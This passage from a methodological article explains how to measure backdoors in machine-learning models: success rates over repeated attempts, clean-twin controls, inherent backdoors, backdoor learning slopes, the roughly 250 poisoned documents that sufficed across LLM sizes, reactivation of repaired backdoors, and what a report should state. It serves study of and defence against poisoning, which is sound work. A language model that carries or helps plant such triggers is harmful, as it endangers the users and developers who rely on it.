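These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this suits an agent that meets the trigger many times, which is reasonable, but it makes the numbers much higher than an ordinary ASR. If every attempt succeeded 1 percent of the time, the rate over 32 attempts would be:

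1 − 0.99³² = 27.5 percent

A backdoor with a 92.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts may succeed in only 8 percent of attempts on average. That is still dangerous in an agent that runs commands, but the 92.7 percent is not comparable to the 99 percent success rate of an image backdoor tested once per picture.

### Choosing a clean control

The best control is a clean twin, a model that differs from the suspect model only in not being poisoned. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) used such twins in *TARE* to check how much accuracy a model really loses when it is repaired. They trained each twin with the same recipe and random seed as its poisoned counterpart, then applied the same repair to both.

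Some published repairs seem to raise accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced this to a setting in a popular benchmark that left the models for three attacks undertrained, so fine-tuning them as a repair also finished their training. For WaNet, the picture-warping attack, three repairs raised the accuracy of clean twins by an average of 1.84 points. When the team corrected the training schedule, the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points. Without the twins, a reader would have wrongly attributed the gain to removing the backdoor.

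The twins in that study weren't perfectly clean, because the benchmark's software couldn't run without any poison. Most had ten poisoned images, and the team accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5 percent. For an attack that blends a second picture into the first, ten images raised the ASR to between 11 and 16 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for models that had never seen the trigger. A contaminated control makes the excess too small, so testers also have to check the control.

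Someone who has just downloaded a model can't train a matching model for comparison without the publisher's data and training recipe. They can instead compare it with one or more trusted models of the same design and, if they use several, report how much the trusted models differ from one another.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Clean controls matter even more when the tester has reconstructed the trigger from the model. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 models from trusted sources for triggers like those of 20 known attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model. They call these backdoors inherent, since normal training on clean data produces them, mainly because of what the dataset contains.

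A small, reliable trigger is poor evidence of tampering, as the natural Trojans in the TrojAI tests also show. In one widely used image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture sent 93.8 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to the same class. A planted patch used for comparison was larger, covering 4.6 percent. In a clean model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a single everyday word could make the model misclassify 90 percent of test reviews.

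For reconstructed triggers, the fair comparison is between the best trigger that a search finds in the suspect and the best that the same search finds in the control. Testing the suspect's trigger on the control isn't enough, because the search fits a trigger to one model's weights, and it will usually work less well on another model even if both are clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch found on the suspect has an ASR of 94 percent there and 20 percent on the control, an apparent excess of 74 points. If the same search on the control finds a different patch of the same size with an ASR of 92 percent, the suspect is hardly unusual.

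Because attackers can exploit inherent backdoors too, the tester should also report the raw attack success rate (ASR), which measures the danger to the user. The excess ASR is evidence about whether someone tampered with the model.

### How quickly a model learns a backdoor

The smallest weight change that flips an answer is one measure of susceptibility, and it applies to an attacker who edits the weights. For poisoned data, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, proposed the backdoor learning slope. They give the poisoned examples an adjustable weight, β, in the quantity that training minimises:

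error on clean examples + β × error on poisoned examples + λ × penalty for complexity

At β = 0 the model ignores the poison, and at β = 1 it counts fully. The backdoor learning curve plots the model's error on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, as β rises. The slope describes how fast this error falls at the very start:

slope = −(2/π) × arctan( change in error per unit of β, at β = 0 )

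The arctangent maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. If the error doesn't fall, the slope is 0. If it falls at a rate of 1, 10 or 100 per unit of β, the slope is 0.5, 0.94 or 0.994.

For simple classifiers, the tester can calculate the slope from the clean model, without training a poisoned model for every setting. The tester works out how far the best weights would shift if the poisoned data counted slightly in training, and how much that shift would change the error on triggered inputs.

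Cinà and colleagues tried this on classifiers that separate two kinds of picture, such as sevens from ones or aeroplanes from frogs. The classifiers learned the backdoor faster when the penalty for complexity was weaker, when a larger share of the training examples was poisoned, and when the trigger was larger or more visible. With some settings, the classifier did well on clean pictures but was not flexible enough to also learn the backdoor. Doubling the width of the trigger patch reduced the number of such settings. A developer can therefore get some protection from a stronger penalty, usually with a small loss of accuracy, but the amount of protection depends on the trigger the attacker chooses.

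The slope is much less useful for deep networks. The exact calculation is unstable there, so the team trained networks with a small β and measured the drop in error, which gives up the advantage of not having to train on poison. These are some of the results with β = 0.01:

| Network | Poisoned data (%) | Training passes | Slope | ASR after full poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5 | 10 | 0.9955 | 41.6 |
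| ResNet18 | 15 | 10 | 0.9955 | 88.0 |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 50 | 0.9986 | 52.6 |
| ResNet50 | 5 | 50 | 0.9992 | 80.7 |

Every slope is close to 1, which suggests that all of these networks learn backdoors easily. The arctangent is part of the reason the slopes are so close together, since 0.9955 and 0.9992 correspond to rates of about 140 and 800. But undoing the arctangent wouldn't separate the two ResNet18 networks with ten training passes, which have the same slope although one has twice the ASR of the other.

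### Counting poisoned examples

For large models, a more direct measure is the dose, the number of poisoned examples needed to push the ASR past a stated threshold. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text suited to its size. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250.

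The number of documents is a better unit for this result than the percentage of training text, because an attacker who posts text on the web has to write the documents, however much other text the developer collects. The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. By percentage, the largest model looks about 22 times as susceptible as the smallest, but by number of documents the two are about the same.

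Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more susceptible. All their models saw the same amount of text and the same share of poison. The table gives the ASR over 32 attempts at the end of all training, for the more successful of two ways of writing the poison:

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur naturally (%) | Rare trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
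| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour during pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested a complicated one that also had to last through several stages of clean training. The final ASR in Hu and colleagues' study therefore reflects both how well the model learned the backdoor and how well it retained it. Larger models were no less vulnerable in either study, although the largest had only 13 billion parameters.

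The two columns of the table also differ by a factor of six to thirteen, even though the models and the amount of poison are the same. A measurement of susceptibility applies only to the attack tested, and a better-designed attack could need less poison.

A tester can compare stages of training by taking several checkpoints from one run and training a copy of each further on data that includes the same poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used this approach on Pythia, a language model whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. Most of their runs started from halfway through Pythia's training. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

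They also kept training some of the poisoned copies on clean text. The copies all started with an ASR near 100 percent, but it fell at different rates. In one pair, the copy whose ASR fell faster at first later had the higher ASR. The dose therefore doesn't predict a backdoor's lifespan. The flatness that Pham and colleagues studied also concerns lifespan rather than susceptibility.

### Low ASR after a repair

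A repaired model can pass a test for a backdoor's presence and still be unusually susceptible to relearning it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored image classifiers with five published methods, all of which cut the ASR to a low level. They then trained the repaired models for five passes over 1,000 pictures, only a few of which had the trigger. The backdoors came back, even after ANP and FST, two of the best repairs, where the ASR recovered by about 82 and 85 percent on average. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR.

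In the control, such a small dose couldn't teach a clean model the backdoor, so the repaired models must have retained part of it.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure what remains. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares three models: the backdoored original, the repaired version, and a clean model. They find the neurons in the original that react most to the trigger, then measure how similar those neurons' activations on triggered inputs are in the other two models. For each layer they calculate

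(similarity of repaired and original − similarity of clean and original) / (1 − similarity of clean and original)

and average the results. A value of 1 means that the repaired model is like the backdoored one, and 0 that it is like the clean one. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the layer scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The coefficient stayed high after many repairs that brought the ASR close to zero. But a repaired model is made from the backdoored one, while the clean model is trained separately, so some of the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored one may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The calculation also requires the trigger, the backdoored original and a clean model, so it is useful to researchers comparing repairs but of little use to someone who has only a downloaded file.

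Zhu and colleagues also showed that a slightly altered trigger could set off the repaired models. Averaged over seven attacks and six repairs on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 17.0 percent with the original trigger and 93.9 percent with an altered one, if the attacker could read the weights. This looks like proof that the backdoors had survived, but the same technique also worked on clean models:

| Network and data | Clean model, attacker reads weights (%) | Repaired model, attacker reads weights (%) | Clean model, queries only (%) | Repaired model, queries only (%) |
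|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet18, road signs | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

The excess on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 is only 8.9 points for an attacker who reads the weights and 2.9 points for one who can only send queries. Most of the apparent reactivation there comes from the ordinary vulnerability of image classifiers to carefully chosen distortions. The excess of 27 to 31 points on Tiny ImageNet is much better evidence of a residual backdoor.

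Min and colleagues found that some repairs last. When they fine-tuned a backdoored model on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.3 percent, and it rose only to 2.2 percent after they tried to restore the backdoor. That repair requires the real trigger, whereas their own method, PAM, uses a reconstructed one and moves the weights further from the backdoored model. After the same attempt to restore the backdoor, PAM's average ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 3.7 and 5.0 percent, depending on the network and the share of poison, though one backdoor recovered to 14 percent. Anyone who reports a successful repair should therefore also report the ASR after a small fixed dose of poison, with a clean control that received the same dose.

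### When the trigger is unknown

Without the trigger, a tester can still run the model on many inputs and look for bad behaviour. Suppose that 1,000 random tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3 percent

The tester can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.3 percent of inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The bound doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, because an attacker doesn't draw them at random.

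If a backdoor works every time a particular token appears, and each test contains one token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the failure rate on these tests is 1 in 50,000, or 0.002 percent, which is well within the bound. The chance that 1,000 tests include the trigger is about 2 percent. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and each test tries one random sequence, that chance falls to about 1 in 125 billion. A clean result correctly bounds the failure rate on random tests, but it doesn't measure the ASR, which is 100 percent in both cases.

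Tests with realistic inputs can still miss a backdoor. One of the triggers that Hu and colleagues used can occur naturally in the file names of one organisation and hardly anywhere else. A million requests from other users might never activate the backdoor, even if a thousand from that organisation might activate it repeatedly. The poisoned models in that study issued the attacker's command in 0.0 percent of samples on a standard set of requests without the trigger.

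To check how well a test detects backdoors, the tester can plant several kinds in copies of a clean model, put the copies in the same state as the suspect model, and count how many backdoors the test detects. If it detects 18 of 20, a clean result on the suspect model is some evidence against backdoors of those kinds, but not against other kinds.

### What to report

A result is useful to someone else only if they can tell which model, which attack and which comparison it describes. The examples continue the invented 4-bit case:

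| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | training stage, precision, pruning, adapters, later changes, hardware and software | released checkpoint rounded to 4 bits, no adapter, batch size 1 |
| Reference model | which trusted original the tester compared it with, and how they verified it | the declared base model, with a valid signature from its publisher |
| Attacker access | what the attacker could change, and how much | direct edits to the weights before release, or 250 documents in the training data |
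| Threshold | what counts as a success, how many attempts each input gets, and what excess counts as a backdoor | attacker's exact label, one attempt, more than 5 points |
| Controls | which clean models went through the same change, and their ASR | three clean models rounded the same way, 5.1 to 6.8 percent |
| Uncertainty | number of inputs and training runs, intervals, and states or triggers not tested | 82.0 ± 2.5 points on 1,000 inputs; 3-bit version not tested |

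The interval in the last row reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test inputs. Another training run could give a different result, so Hu and colleagues trained most of their poisoned models three times, and Xu and colleagues repeated their main experiments with 11 seeds. If the result comes from a scanner instead of a known trigger, the report also needs to include the scanner's detection and false-positive rates for that model state, because most warnings are false when backdoors are rare.
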